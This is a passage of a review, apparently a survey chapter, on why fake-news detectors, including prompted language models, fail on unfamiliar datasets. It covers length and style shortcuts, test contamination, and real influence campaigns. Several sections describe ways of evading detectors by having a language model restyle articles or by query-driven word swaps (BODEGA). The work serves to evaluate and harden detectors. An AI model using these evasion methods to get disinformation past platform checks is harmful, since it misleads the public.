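The detectors in the second row did slightly worse on posts and claims than on articles. They would have done better on posts and claims if matching the genre mattered a lot, so the article datasets may simply be easier. The results look similar when the datasets are divided by subject. Detectors trained on general datasets averaged 0.58 on other general datasets and 0.51 on narrow ones, while those trained on narrow datasets averaged 0.53 on general datasets and 0.52 on other narrow ones.

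All of these scores are close to guessing, so genre and subject can make little difference to them. Quirks of the training collection could cause most of the loss even when the test collection has the same genre and a similar subject. Hoy and Koulouri's results also suggest this, since their detectors failed on political articles from the same period.

### From ISOT articles to LIAR statements

Verma tested three detectors trained on ISOT, including DistilBERT, on 1,267 statements from LIAR, with LIAR's six ratings merged into two. Their AUC was close to 1 on ISOT but between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Labeling every LIAR statement "real" would have been correct about 56% of the time, and all three detectors were less accurate than that.

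The published figures imply that the detectors leaned toward calling statements fake, giving that label to roughly 60% of them, including more than half of the true ones. This would be expected if the detectors had learned to classify only text in Reuters' style as real, since a politician's remark doesn't read like an agency report. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't fully explain the errors, because every statement contained at least one term in the linear detectors' vocabulary.

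Verma acknowledges that LIAR's statements are much shorter than ISOT's articles, so the test changes the kind of text as well as its source. LIAR is also a hard dataset. Even after training on LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of it, DeBERTa reached an F1 of only 0.63. It is therefore fairer to compare the ISOT detectors' results on LIAR with that score than with their near-perfect scores on ISOT.

The collapse on LIAR exaggerates the effect of changing the source, but detectors trained on ISOT also fail on other collections of articles, where the objection doesn't apply. Hoy and Koulouri's detectors averaged 52% on other datasets of full articles, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues' DeBERTa model had an average F1 of 0.49 on five other article collections.

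### Length as a shortcut

A detector may also rely on length, a much cruder cue than style. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines two Urdu news datasets. In Ax-to-Grind, fake items average 117 words and real ones 35, apparently because the real items are brief news reports and many of the fake ones are longer opinion pieces. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words.

Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on Ax-to-Grind, where it had an F1 of 0.929. When tested on Notri-Fact, which is half fake and half real, it labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. A detector trained on Notri-Fact had an F1 of 0.954 on that dataset and 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind. Haroon's explanation is that the first detector learned to label long items fake, and every item in Notri-Fact is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind. The second detector couldn't learn that rule because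 its training articles were all of similar length.

The explanation fits the pattern of errors, but Haroon's attempt to confirm it was inconclusive. When he cut every item in Ax-to-Grind to 50 words and retrained the detector, F1 fell by only 0.007, so the detector can do almost as well on that dataset without the full difference in length. But the cut didn't remove the difference entirely, because many real items are shorter than 50 words. A better check would have been to run the retrained detector on Notri-Fact, with those articles also cut to 50 words, and see whether it still labeled nearly everything fake.

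Length is a less convincing explanation for Haroon's results in English. Detectors trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, or the reverse, were right about half the time. Haroon suggests that this is partly because fake articles in WELFake are longer than real ones, at 893 words compared with 679. But the detector received only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article, and the average WELFake article has 1,127, so for most articles it couldn't have detected the difference in length. Publishers' styles, which Haroon also blames, are a more likely cause.

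Haroon's headline scores for these failures, such as a "macro F1" of 0.005, make them look worse than they are. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for fake and real items, so a detector that gives the same answer every time on balanced data scores about 0.33. The 0.005 seems to be the F1 for real items alone.

### Language models without task training

A language model prompted without labelled examples can't learn quirks that come from how a dataset was collected. It has to rely on general knowledge and on the patterns it has already learned to associate with fake news.

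Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, beat DeBERTa on seven of the ten datasets when DeBERTa was trained without the dataset being tested. On Cidii, Qwen scored 0.92, almost as high as DeBERTa when its training data included Cidii. On LIAR-PLUS, Qwen scored only 0.58, the same as DeBERTa trained with examples from that dataset. Qwen's median F1 was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all four protocols.

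That stability isn't an achievement in itself, because the model did no training and only the items it had to classify changed between protocols. The score matters more. At 0.77, it is well above the fine-tuned detectors' scores on unfamiliar datasets, though below DeBERTa's 0.865 on familiar ones.

When labelled examples were added to the prompt, performance again depended partly on which dataset the examples came from. On ISOT, Llama3-8B, a smaller model, improved from 0.73 to 0.88 when its examples came from ISOT. When they came from the nine other datasets, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.63. A model can pick up patterns specific to one dataset from even a handful of examples, which helps on that dataset but may cause errors on another.

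Other experiments are less encouraging about prompted models. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral and Llama 3 on 16 datasets. Mistral averaged 54% accuracy and Llama 3 averaged 59%, while detectors trained on the same datasets averaged 77% to 80%. The choice of datasets, models and prompts makes a big difference.

All of these are small open models, far behind the strongest commercial ones. Some studies from 2026 tested larger or newer models, but on different, related tasks. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) asked models to spot altered financial news without any reference material. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 58.4% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5 Mini rose from 45.2% with no examples to 57.5% with eight. Models did far better when they could compare two texts, which suggests that the main difficulty was the lack of reference material.

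*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models at classifying how Reddit users respond to misinformation. A fine-tuned RoBERTa beat every prompted model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On replies that expressed belief in the false claim, its F1 was 0.52, while no prompted model with balanced overall performance exceeded 0.34. Fine-tuning still seems to have an advantage when labelled examples of the exact task are available.

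The highest scores come from *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which tested 21 language models on detecting cancer misinformation on Reddit. Without examples, GPT-5.5 had a weighted F1 of 0.885, and the older GPT-4o had 0.888. With examples, GPT-4o scored 0.891 and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.893. The researchers then ran these two models on their whole collection of about 134,000 posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were flagged by both. Another 3,153 were flagged by just one model, so one of the two must have been wrong about each of them. Two detectors with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore disagree on most of the posts that either one flags when misinformation is rare.

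None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026, so they may understate what the best current models can do. They also don't repeat the ten-dataset tests on which Qwen scored well.

### Whether the models have seen the answers

A language model may do well on an old dataset because its training text contained the answers. That text comes largely from the web and may include the dataset itself, with its labels, as well as later fact-checks and news reports about the same events. If a model trained in 2024 is tested on rumours from 2019 about the Notre-Dame fire, its training text could include five years of reporting on the fire.

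Memorised labels are useless outside the dataset. Knowledge from later reports helps with old rumours that resurface, but those reports don't exist yet when a campaign starts a new rumour. With either kind of exposure, the score overstates how well the model would do on new claims.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues couldn't check what data their models had been trained on. They argue that earlier exposure to the test data probably had a limited effect, because some scores fell when the prompt included examples from other datasets. This is weak evidence, since a confusing prompt could lower the score of a model that had memorised the answers.

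*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) presents an evaluation designed to get around contamination and applies it to 17 language models from 2024 and early 2025. For one part, Xu and Yan wrote 100 real and 100 fake stories in the style of recent PolitiFact material, so that no model could have seen the exact texts. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with an F1 of 0.72. GPT-4o scored 0.58 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.40. Xu and Yan's stories may be harder than those in older datasets, so the low scores don't measure contamination directly.

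Another part replaces real names in LIAR2, an enlarged version of LIAR, with invented ones. For example, "Pfizer suppressed reports of vaccine side effects" becomes a claim about "VaxGen". A model that relies on what it remembers about Pfizer should do worse after the change. Most models' accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points in either direction, though two Llama models lost 9 and 10. This suggests that most of the models weren't relying heavily on remembered names. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of memory. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a model was using an unfair shortcut, because changing the name removes knowledge that a human fact-checker would use.

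The last part uses new claims from X, along with web search results. Xu and Yan labelled the claims days later, after fact-checkers had reached a verdict.

To test how much contamination could affect scores, Xu and Yan fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on labelled test material. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on the claims from X and from 0.40 to 0.52 on the newly written stories. After fine-tuning, it scored 18 points lower with invented names than with the real ones. The combined TripleFact score, which penalises such a drop, started at 0.53 and stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 throughout.

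The 23-point rise shows how much direct exposure to a test can inflate a score. It can't be used to estimate how contaminated released models are, because few of them are likely to have trained so heavily on one test. It is unknown whether exposure inflated Qwen's 0.92 on Cidii, or by how much. A cleaner test would use only items published after the model's training data ended.

### Attempts to improve transfer

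The simplest remedy is to train on more varied data. In Dell’Oglio and colleagues' experiments, training on nine datasets instead of one raised DeBERTa's median F1 on unfamiliar data from 0.535 to 0.60, a real but small gain for so much added variety. Training on several datasets helped much more when the training data also included a few items from the target dataset. The method is therefore useful to an operator who can quickly label a few hundred posts from a new campaign, but much less useful before anyone has noticed the campaign.

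MERMAID is a detector designed for unfamiliar subjects. It contains several specialised networks, called experts, and a gate that selects which experts classify each text. The gate is meant to send a text on a new subject to the experts trained on the most similar material.

When trained on nine full datasets, MERMAID beat or equalled every other trained detector on six of the ten held-out datasets. Its median F1 was 0.645, compared with DeBERTa's 0.60. It reached 0.81 on Politifact, where DeBERTa scored 0.67, but only 0.48 on the COVID-19 posts in Infodemic, where DeBERTa scored 0.60. Qwen's median was 12 points higher than MERMAID's.

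MERMAID also needs a lot of data. When trained on the mix of 200 items per dataset, its F1 on Cidii was 0.25. The gate sent most texts to the same expert, so the experts had not specialised. In a follow-up with six datasets, doubling the number of items raised its score on Cidii from 0.52 to 0.82, but its score on a combined test set fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

Wan and colleagues instead tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. They first planted shortcuts to demonstrate the problem. They had a language model rewrite fake and real texts, for instance in a formal or informal tone, and arranged the data so that the link between tone and label in the training set was reversed in the test set. Human checks suggested that the rewriting rarely changed whether a text was true.

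DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7% when the planted cue was tone. Guessing would give about 50% on balanced data, so a score this low means the detector followed the cue and ignored almost everything else. Mistral, which was used without training, scored 53.9% before and 54.3% after. The test is deliberately extreme, and a new dataset will rarely reverse an old cue so completely. It shows which features a detector learns to rely on most in training, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the detector would lose in use.

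Reversing cues that already existed in the datasets had less consistent effects. DeBERTa's accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 75% to 25% when the team reversed the link between sentiment and label, but on several other datasets accuracy hardly changed or even rose after such a reversal. The percentages are so coarse that some test sets must have been tiny, which makes any single result weak evidence.

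The proposed fix, SMF, uses a language model to add paraphrases, factual summaries and emotionally neutral versions of the training texts. A detector that sees the same content in several styles should rely less on style. Wan and colleagues report that SMF consistently made five detectors more robust to planted cues on all 16 datasets. But a detector that resists cues planted by a language model may still fail on a new dataset. A summary of a celebrity rumour is still about a celebrity, so the detector can still use subject matter as a shortcut.

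Suprem and Pu tried to improve performance on unfamiliar datasets by letting the detector abstain. It withholds a verdict when its predicted label for a text differs from the label of the nearest group of training examples. This raised F1 by 0.1 to 0.2 in several experiments. One detector's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on a set of COVID-19 articles but fell slightly on another dataset. The higher scores cover only the items that the detector labeled, and people would have to deal with the rest.

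*E-CaTCH* (2025) reports much better transfer than any of these studies. Its detector combines text and images and groups posts by event. Trained on one dataset and tested on another, it was 88% to 90% accurate in all four combinations reported. In two of them, it was trained on a small dataset and tested on Fakeddit, the collection of Reddit posts labelled by forum. It scored about 89% on Fakeddit without training on posts from those forums, which is higher than BERT-based models had scored after training on Fakeddit itself. Images may account for some of the difference, but it is hard to see how training on posts about COVID-19 could enable a detector to tell Reddit forums apart, and the result needs independent replication.

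### When "fake" changes its meaning

Some of the apparent loss in these experiments comes from how the datasets label items rather than from the detector. In FakeVsSatire, every item labelled "real" is satire. A perfect fact-checker who treated satire as false would call all 486 items fake and score only 58% accuracy. Qwen did worse on this dataset than on any other, but its verdicts may have been more sensible than its score suggests. LIAR-PLUS counts half-true statements as real, while other datasets contain few such borderline cases.

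To see how much satire mattered, Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated one analysis without the datasets that contain it. The scores changed somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. Differing definitions also can't easily explain DeBERTa's failure on the Notre-Dame fire data, where the labels are ordinary fact-checking verdicts and Qwen scored 0.83. Nobody has measured how much of the drop in scores comes from differing definitions. Measuring this would require relabelling several datasets under one rule.

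The test data are also still research data. Between 36% and 58% of the items in each of the ten datasets are fake, and the people who wrote the items weren't trying to evade the detector being tested. If a detector fails on the tenth dataset, there is little reason to expect it to work on material that differs more from its training data. But passing would only show that it works on another collection of texts that somebody had already found, selected and judged.

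## Experiments in which the text is rewritten

A campaign's writers may try to evade a detector, and researchers can imitate them by altering test articles and running the detector again. Some experiments change an article's facts but keep its style, to test whether the detector responds to truth at all. Others keep the message but change the style, to test how the detector handles *adversarial rewriting*, which means rewording a text so that a detector misjudges it.

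### Changing the facts and keeping the style

Xiao and Mayer repeated a 2021 study in which Nasir and co-authors trained a neural network to classify news articles. The network scored 99.5% on ISOT, whose real articles all come from Reuters. On FA-KES, a set of 804 reports about the war in Syria, it scored 52.1%, slightly less than the 53% it would have got by calling every report true.

Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*. They made half of each set false by changing names, reversing statements and altering statistics, while keeping the tone and house style.

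| Test articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reuters, all true | 72.7% |
| *New York Times*, all true | 67.3% |
| Reuters, half edited to be false | 50.7% |
| *New York Times*, half edited to be false | 49.2% |

On the half-edited sets, the detector did no better than chance. Each set had only 100 articles, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way, but the results are still far below 99.5%.

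The study's false-positive and false-negative rates are less reliable than its accuracies. A detector that is right about 72.7% of a set of true articles must be wrong about 27.3% of them, but the paper gives an error rate of 71%. It also reports that the detector labeled every true article in the half-edited Reuters set as false. If so, its accuracy on the original Reuters set could not have exceeded 50%, because those articles made up half of that set. "Positive" seems to mean "true" in some rows and "fake" in others.

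Whichever meaning is right, the shares of edited and unedited articles that the detector called true differed by only about two percentage points in each half-edited set. Xiao and Mayer also conclude that house style strongly affects the verdicts, but this conclusion relies on the doubtful error rates. The difference in accuracy between the two unedited sets was not statistically significant.

The edited articles present false content in the style of a reputable outlet, a combination that ISOT lacks. The detector did not separate them from the unedited ones, as it would have if it classified articles by their content. But a careful human reader who couldn't look anything up would also miss most altered statistics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what the 99.5% measured than about whether this network is worse than other text-only detectors.

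An older experiment had a similar result with machine-written text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used Grover, a language model trained on news, and its companion detector. Grover generated answers to questions about CNN articles, and people then marked each answer true or false. One article reported that Argentina's president had appealed for dialogue with farmers, but Grover's answer attributed the appeal to one of her opponents.

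After training on examples of such answers, the detector told true from false with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, since false answers tended to be longer, and on short answers it fell to 62%. A volunteer doing the same task had an F1 of 0.68, about the same as the detector's 0.71, while a second volunteer who could look things up reached 0.84. These were only two people judging about 100 examples, but the difference suggests that outside evidence helps more than a closer reading of the text.

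Schuster and colleagues also reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing negations. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and only 65% of the time with ten.

### Machine authorship and falsehood

After training on a different task, the same detector could tell human-written articles from ones containing machine-written text with about 95% accuracy, even when the machine had added only one sentence. The fairest comparison between the tasks is on answers about CNN articles, where the detector distinguished machine answers from human ones with 83% accuracy, but true machine answers from false ones with only 71%.

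Detecting that a machine wrote a text would show that the text is false only if honest writers never used language models. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that legitimate and malicious publishers might use the same model, which would give true and false articles the same style. The systems they tested are long out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Suppose that machines wrote 300 of 1,000 articles and people wrote the other 700, and that 30 of the machine-written articles and 20 of the human-written ones are false. A perfect detector of machine authorship would flag 300 articles, only 10% of them false, and would miss 40% of the false articles. Machine authorship can still be a useful clue in an investigation, for instance if an account that claims to belong to a local resident posts only generated text. That would suggest that the account is deceptive,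 but the posts themselves could be true.

Detecting machine authorship is also harder outside the laboratory. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested detectors on news-like posts of about 500 characters. They assumed a moderately skilled attacker who can run a small open model but can't retrain it. Simple changes to how the text was generated defeated all the ready-made detectors they tried. A detector they trained themselves on American news coped with new language models and unfamiliar attacks, but it flagged too many human-written BBC articles as machine-written.

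The researchers set their detectors to flag at most 5% of the human-written posts in their own data. Even if a detector kept to a 5% rate on other data and caught every machine-written post, only about 17% of its flags would be correct in a stream where machines write 1% of posts.

### Changing the style and keeping the message

Tests of deliberate evasion used to be rare. Of the papers on detecting fake articles that Xiao and Mayer reviewed, only one included such a test, in which detection accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

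Language models have made these tests much easier to run. The best-known one, *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024), used three datasets, each with equal numbers of real and fake articles. Two were PolitiFact and GossipCop, the halves of FakeNewsNet. The third, LUN, contains reliable news alongside satire, hoaxes and propaganda. GPT-3.5 rewrote the fake test articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

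The table gives F1 before and after the rewriting for three of the 13 detectors they tested and for SheepDog, which they designed to resist such rewriting. These are macro F1 scores, so random guessing would get about 50%.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
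| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

All 13 detectors got worse on all three datasets, by about 3 to 38 points. Where a detector scored far below 50%, the rewriting had reversed many of its verdicts, so it was relying on style even though it had not been trained on the dataset.

These losses probably exaggerate what a campaign could achieve, because the experiment rewrites fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, while a campaign can rewrite only its own stories. Wu and colleagues also tested other publishers' styles, and the results suggest that disguising the real news caused much of the loss. On LUN, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 52.5 to 68.3 when the real articles imitated *The Sun*, a British tabloid, instead of the *National Enquirer*. It rose by only about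 one point when the fake articles imitated the *New York Times* instead of CNN.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three newer but still small language models on the same articles, without training them. For every model and dataset, accuracy in the worst case again fell below chance. On LUN, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 87% to about 37% when the real articles were rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*, and to about 59% when they were rewritten in the style of *The Sun*.

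The study doesn't report results for real and fake articles separately, but these figures limit what they could be. At 37% accuracy on a balanced test set, the error rates for real and fake articles must add up to 126%. Even if Llama 3 got every real article wrong, it missed at least 26% of the disguised fakes. By the same reasoning, the 59% result means it missed at most 82%. Before the rewriting, it could have missed anything up to 26%. The results are therefore consistent with either a large increase in missed fakes or almost no increase.

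Singh and colleagues also compared articles with versions rewritten in different tones. Sensational or emotional rewriting reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Objective or neutral rewriting largely preserved the reliability of the models' confidence and slightly raised accuracy on GossipCop. This seems reassuring, since a campaign posing as a serious news outlet would choose a sober tone.

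But those averages also combine real and fake articles. If a sober tone makes everything look more credible, a detector will miss more fakes but wrongly flag fewer real articles, and the two changes can cancel out in the average. Separate results for the fakes are needed to tell whether a sober tone helps them evade detection. Singh and colleagues also caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, and that its sensational texts may be unusually alike.

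The models remained about as confident when they were wrong. If a platform sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers, the reviewers would never see these confident mistakes.

### Whether the message survives

These experiments give each rewritten article the label of the original, which is valid only if the rewriting doesn't change whether the article is true. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check whether originals and their objective-style versions supported each other's central claims, and it judged that they did in 86% to 89% of cases. The claim may have changed in the remaining 11% to 14%, and GPT-3.5 had also done the rewriting. The published check didn't cover the tabloid versions, where exaggeration could easily turn a true story into a misleading one.

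A small change in wording can change what a story claims. In one of the study's examples, a gossip story refers to photographs of a president's daughter smoking marijuana, while the sober version says the photographs "allegedly" show this. The sober version is still hostile, but it asserts less, so a detector that gave it a milder verdict would not be entirely wrong.

Later work has extended these tests from publishers' styles to emotions. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) describes rewriting test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness, and states the assumption that the labels still apply.

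### Training detectors on rewritten text

SheepDog is based on the idea that a detector should give an article the same verdict however someone words it. For each training article, a language model writes one version in a sober tone and another in a sensational or emotional one. The detector then learns by minimising the sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

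The first penalty is for getting the original article's label wrong. The second is for giving the rewritten versions a different verdict from the original. The third is for failing to predict the reasons a language model lists for doubting each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewritten versions. Removing them lowered SheepDog's F1 on the disguised LUN articles from 85.6 to 53.3, barely above RoBERTa's 52.5. Removing the reasons lowered it only to 84.8.

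SheepDog's F1 was also 9 points higher than the next-best detector's on the unaltered LUN articles. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to LUN's training and test data coming from different publishers, but they also write that they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both.

The defence worked less well when the training styles were a poor match for the test. Wu and colleagues trained with one sober and one unreliable style at a time. F1 on the disguised LUN articles was about 86 when the unreliable style was "sensational" and about 77 when it was "emotionally triggering". The lower score is still better than that of any detector without the defence, but changing the adjective lowered F1 by 9 points even though the same language model wrote the training and test versions.

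Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, argue that a detector can memorise a fixed set of styles, so their defence, AdStyle, keeps changing the styles. In each of ten training rounds, a language model proposes new styles, and the detector trains on articles rewritten in a varied selection of those that confuse it but preserve the articles' meaning.

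They report AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks the articles. The scores for rewritten articles are averages over four tests, each using the style of a different newspaper or broadcaster.

| Training method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original articles | 0.936 | 0.865 | 0.989 |
| Ordinary training, rewritten articles | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
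| SheepDog, rewritten articles | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle, rewritten articles | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

AdStyle had the highest score on rewritten articles from each of the three datasets, but its lead over SheepDog was small except on PolitiFact, where the test set had only about 155 articles. The lead was larger when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training data, AdStyle scored 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653.

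The rewriting also reduced the performance of ordinary detectors less here than in Wu and colleagues' experiment, possibly because each test seems to have given real and fake articles the same style, which removes a clue instead of reversing it. AUC may also understate the problem. If a sober style makes every article look less suspicious, the ranking can stay the same while most fakes fall below a platform's threshold.

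AdStyle's benefit mostly carried over to a rewriting model it hadn't trained with. When Google's Gemini-Pro, instead of GPT-3.5, rewrote the PolitiFact articles, AdStyle's AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for ordinary training. It also kept its lead when the rewriting model summarised the articles or received explicit instructions to evade detection. These results are encouraging, but they cover one small dataset, and none involves an opponent who studies AdStyle and adapts to it.

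### Attackers who can query the detector

An attacker can restyle an article without knowing anything about the detector. Other experiments assume an attacker who can submit many versions of a text and see how the detector classifies each one.

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, created a shared test of this kind called BODEGA, so that researchers could compare attacks and detectors on equal terms. It covers hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours, with about 400 texts to attack for each. The attacks mostly replace single words or characters. Each altered text receives a score between 0 and 1:

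$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{verdict changed} \times \text{similarity of meaning} \times \text{similarity of spelling}$$

The first factor in the BODEGA score is 1 if the detector's verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The other two are higher for attacks that stay close to the original text. A complete rewrite in CNN's style would therefore score poorly even if it fooled the detector and kept the message, so BODEGA results can't be compared directly with results from restyling experiments.

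Przybyła and colleagues found that small changes could fool every common type of detector they tested, and that larger models were often easier to fool. Attacks on Gemma, a Google language model with billions of parameters, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the much smaller BERT. So a detector that is more accurate on unaltered text isn't necessarily harder to fool. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses the same tasks to test changes that language models generate.

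In one of BODEGA's examples, a detector labelled a sentence as containing propaganda, with 95% confidence. After trying 26 versions, an attack program found that replacing one word, "despite", with "given" was enough to make the detector label the sentence free of propaganda, with 55% confidence. The study counts this as a small change in meaning, although it turns a concession into a reason.

The number of attempts matters because a platform doesn't normally show users its detector's scores. A campaign would have to post each version and wait to see whether it disappeared, and might lose accounts doing so. Przybyła and colleagues likewise criticise earlier tests for ignoring the number of queries. In the hyperpartisan task, articles are labelled by publisher, so fooling a detector there means disguising the kind of outlet an article came from.

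### The cost of checking the content instead

If style is easy to change, a platform could check an article's claims instead. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, studied how much work this would take. They had seven recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write misleading articles on 60 topics, either from scratch or by distorting a true article. Another language model rated how difficult each article would be to verify. The study doesn't measure how often detectors catch the articles.

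Articles based on true ones usually looked more credible, because they kept the originals' references to real institutions. Many of their claims also remained true. A fact-checking program with web search found support for 25% to 83% of the claims, depending on how the team had produced the articles, compared with about 96% of those in the originals. A detector that looks for false statements could therefore rate most of a misleading article as accurate.

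Producing an article cost 1.5 US cents on average, and checking it with the program cost 17.9 cents. For individual models, checking cost between 4 and 169 times as much as writing. Platforms therefore have a reason to check only articles that a cheaper method has already flagged, but that method may be one of the detectors that rewriting can fool. The ratio overstates the cost of checking a campaign that repeats its claims, because one fact-check can cover every article that makes the same claim.

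### From rewritten test articles to real campaigns

The objection that real campaigns can't see a detector's output applies to BODEGA's attacks but much less to restyling, which needs only a language model and the name of a newspaper. A writer could also adopt a sober style from the start, without knowing that any detector exists.

The more serious problem is that published restyling results rarely show what a platform would need to know, which is how many more fake articles would get through if they were disguised. A more realistic test would measure this by disguising only the fake articles and fixing the threshold in advance.

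None of these studies measures what an author loses by rewriting. In the theory of strategic classification, authors rewrite only if they gain more from evading the detector than they lose by changing the text. With language models, rewriting takes very little time or money. But if people share a story because it is sensational, a sober version may reach fewer of them, so a campaign might prefer to keep the sensational version and lose some posts to the detector.

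Rewriting is only one of a campaign's options. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, list it alongside fake comments, simulated personas, artificial sharing and planted evidence. A campaign whose posts keep being removed could use any of these, or open new accounts and post the same text again. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend replacing fixed accuracy tests with evaluations that consider the whole system and give attackers a limited budget. Under such a test, a detector that is easy to fool could still be useful if fooling it used up money or accounts that the campaign needed elsewhere.

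## Case reports of what real campaigns publish

Whether a campaign has reason to restyle its articles depends on what it publishes. Governments, platforms, journalists and academics have exposed several campaigns and described them in detail. Only part of what these campaigns published was wholly invented news, and much of the rest would have passed a fact-check.

### Real news from fake local outlets

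Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) had about 400 people producing memes, comments and invented personas around the 2016 election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll*, Yin, Roscher and colleagues (2018) sorted by website about 209,000 links shared from January to November 2016 by 556 IRA Twitter accounts that did not post in Russian.

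Local American news outlets received 30% of the links and national ones 11%. Only 6% led to "junk news", sites on a published list of unreliable sources. Politically engaged Twitter users in a comparison sample sent 4% of their links to such sites, so a program that looked for these links could barely have distinguished the two groups. Almost half of the IRA accounts never linked to a junk news site. That doesn't prove everything they posted was true, because the study rated websites rather than articles, and about half of all the links led to other things, such as YouTube videos.

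Most of the local news came from 27 accounts that posed as local outlets, with names like "KansasDailyNews". In *Inauthentic Newsfeeds and Agenda Setting in a Coordinated Inauthentic Information Operation*, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues asked why the IRA would distribute accurate local news. They took 267,745 tweets from a separate list of 38 IRA accounts that claimed to be local news providers, and compared them with 1.13 million tweets from the real newspapers and broadcasters that the accounts copied. They labelled 1,000 tweets by hand according to whether the tweets depicted unrest, such as crime or failing institutions, and trained a program to label the rest.

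Over the whole period, the odds that a tweet depicted unrest were 34% higher for the IRA accounts than for the outlets they copied. The difference was 10% before August 2016 and 100% from then until the end of the year. Ehrett and colleagues conclude that the accounts selected real news to make the United States look more dangerous before the election. Yin and colleagues suggest the accounts may have had another motive, to build a reputation for later use.

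Whatever the motive, a program that judges one tweet at a time has little evidence to use. If 30% of a real outlet's tweets depict unrest, odds 34% higher would raise that share to about 36%, and doubled odds would raise it to 46%. The bias is in the selection of tweets, and each one could be accurate. The account's claim to be a local news outlet was false.

The agency's posts on Reddit were even further from fake news. In April 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the IRA. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) notes that these accounts had made more than 14,000 posts, most often in r/funny, a forum for jokes. BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Used Reddit To Post Cat Pictures, Racist Jokes* reports that pictures of cute animals did best. Most of the accounts, 662 according to Gizmodo, had zero karma,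 Reddit's measure of how other users have voted on an account's posts. A cat picture is neither true nor false, so fact-checkers would not review it and it would not appear in a dataset built from fact-checks.

### Opinion on copied news sites

A Russian operation that researchers named Doppelganger copied the websites of established news outlets and used fake social media profiles and paid advertisements to send readers to the copies. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) sought control of 32 web domains. It attributes the operation to Russian companies, including the Social Design Agency, working under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration.

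One of the sites, washingtonpost.pm, was a nearly identical copy of the *Washington Post*'s, down to links to the newspaper's real articles. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, describes the site's content in *Doppelganger* (2024). Many articles carried the name of a real *Post* reporter, Loveday Morris. One, with "Goodbye, Ukraine!" in its headline, argued that the war had exposed problems within NATO. Another predicted that the Democrats would resort to large-scale electoral fraud. A few made claims that someone could check, such as a headline that over 25% of Americans go hungry, but much of the material was opinion or prediction. FakeNewsNet would have left that material out because it excludes articles that nobody can verify.

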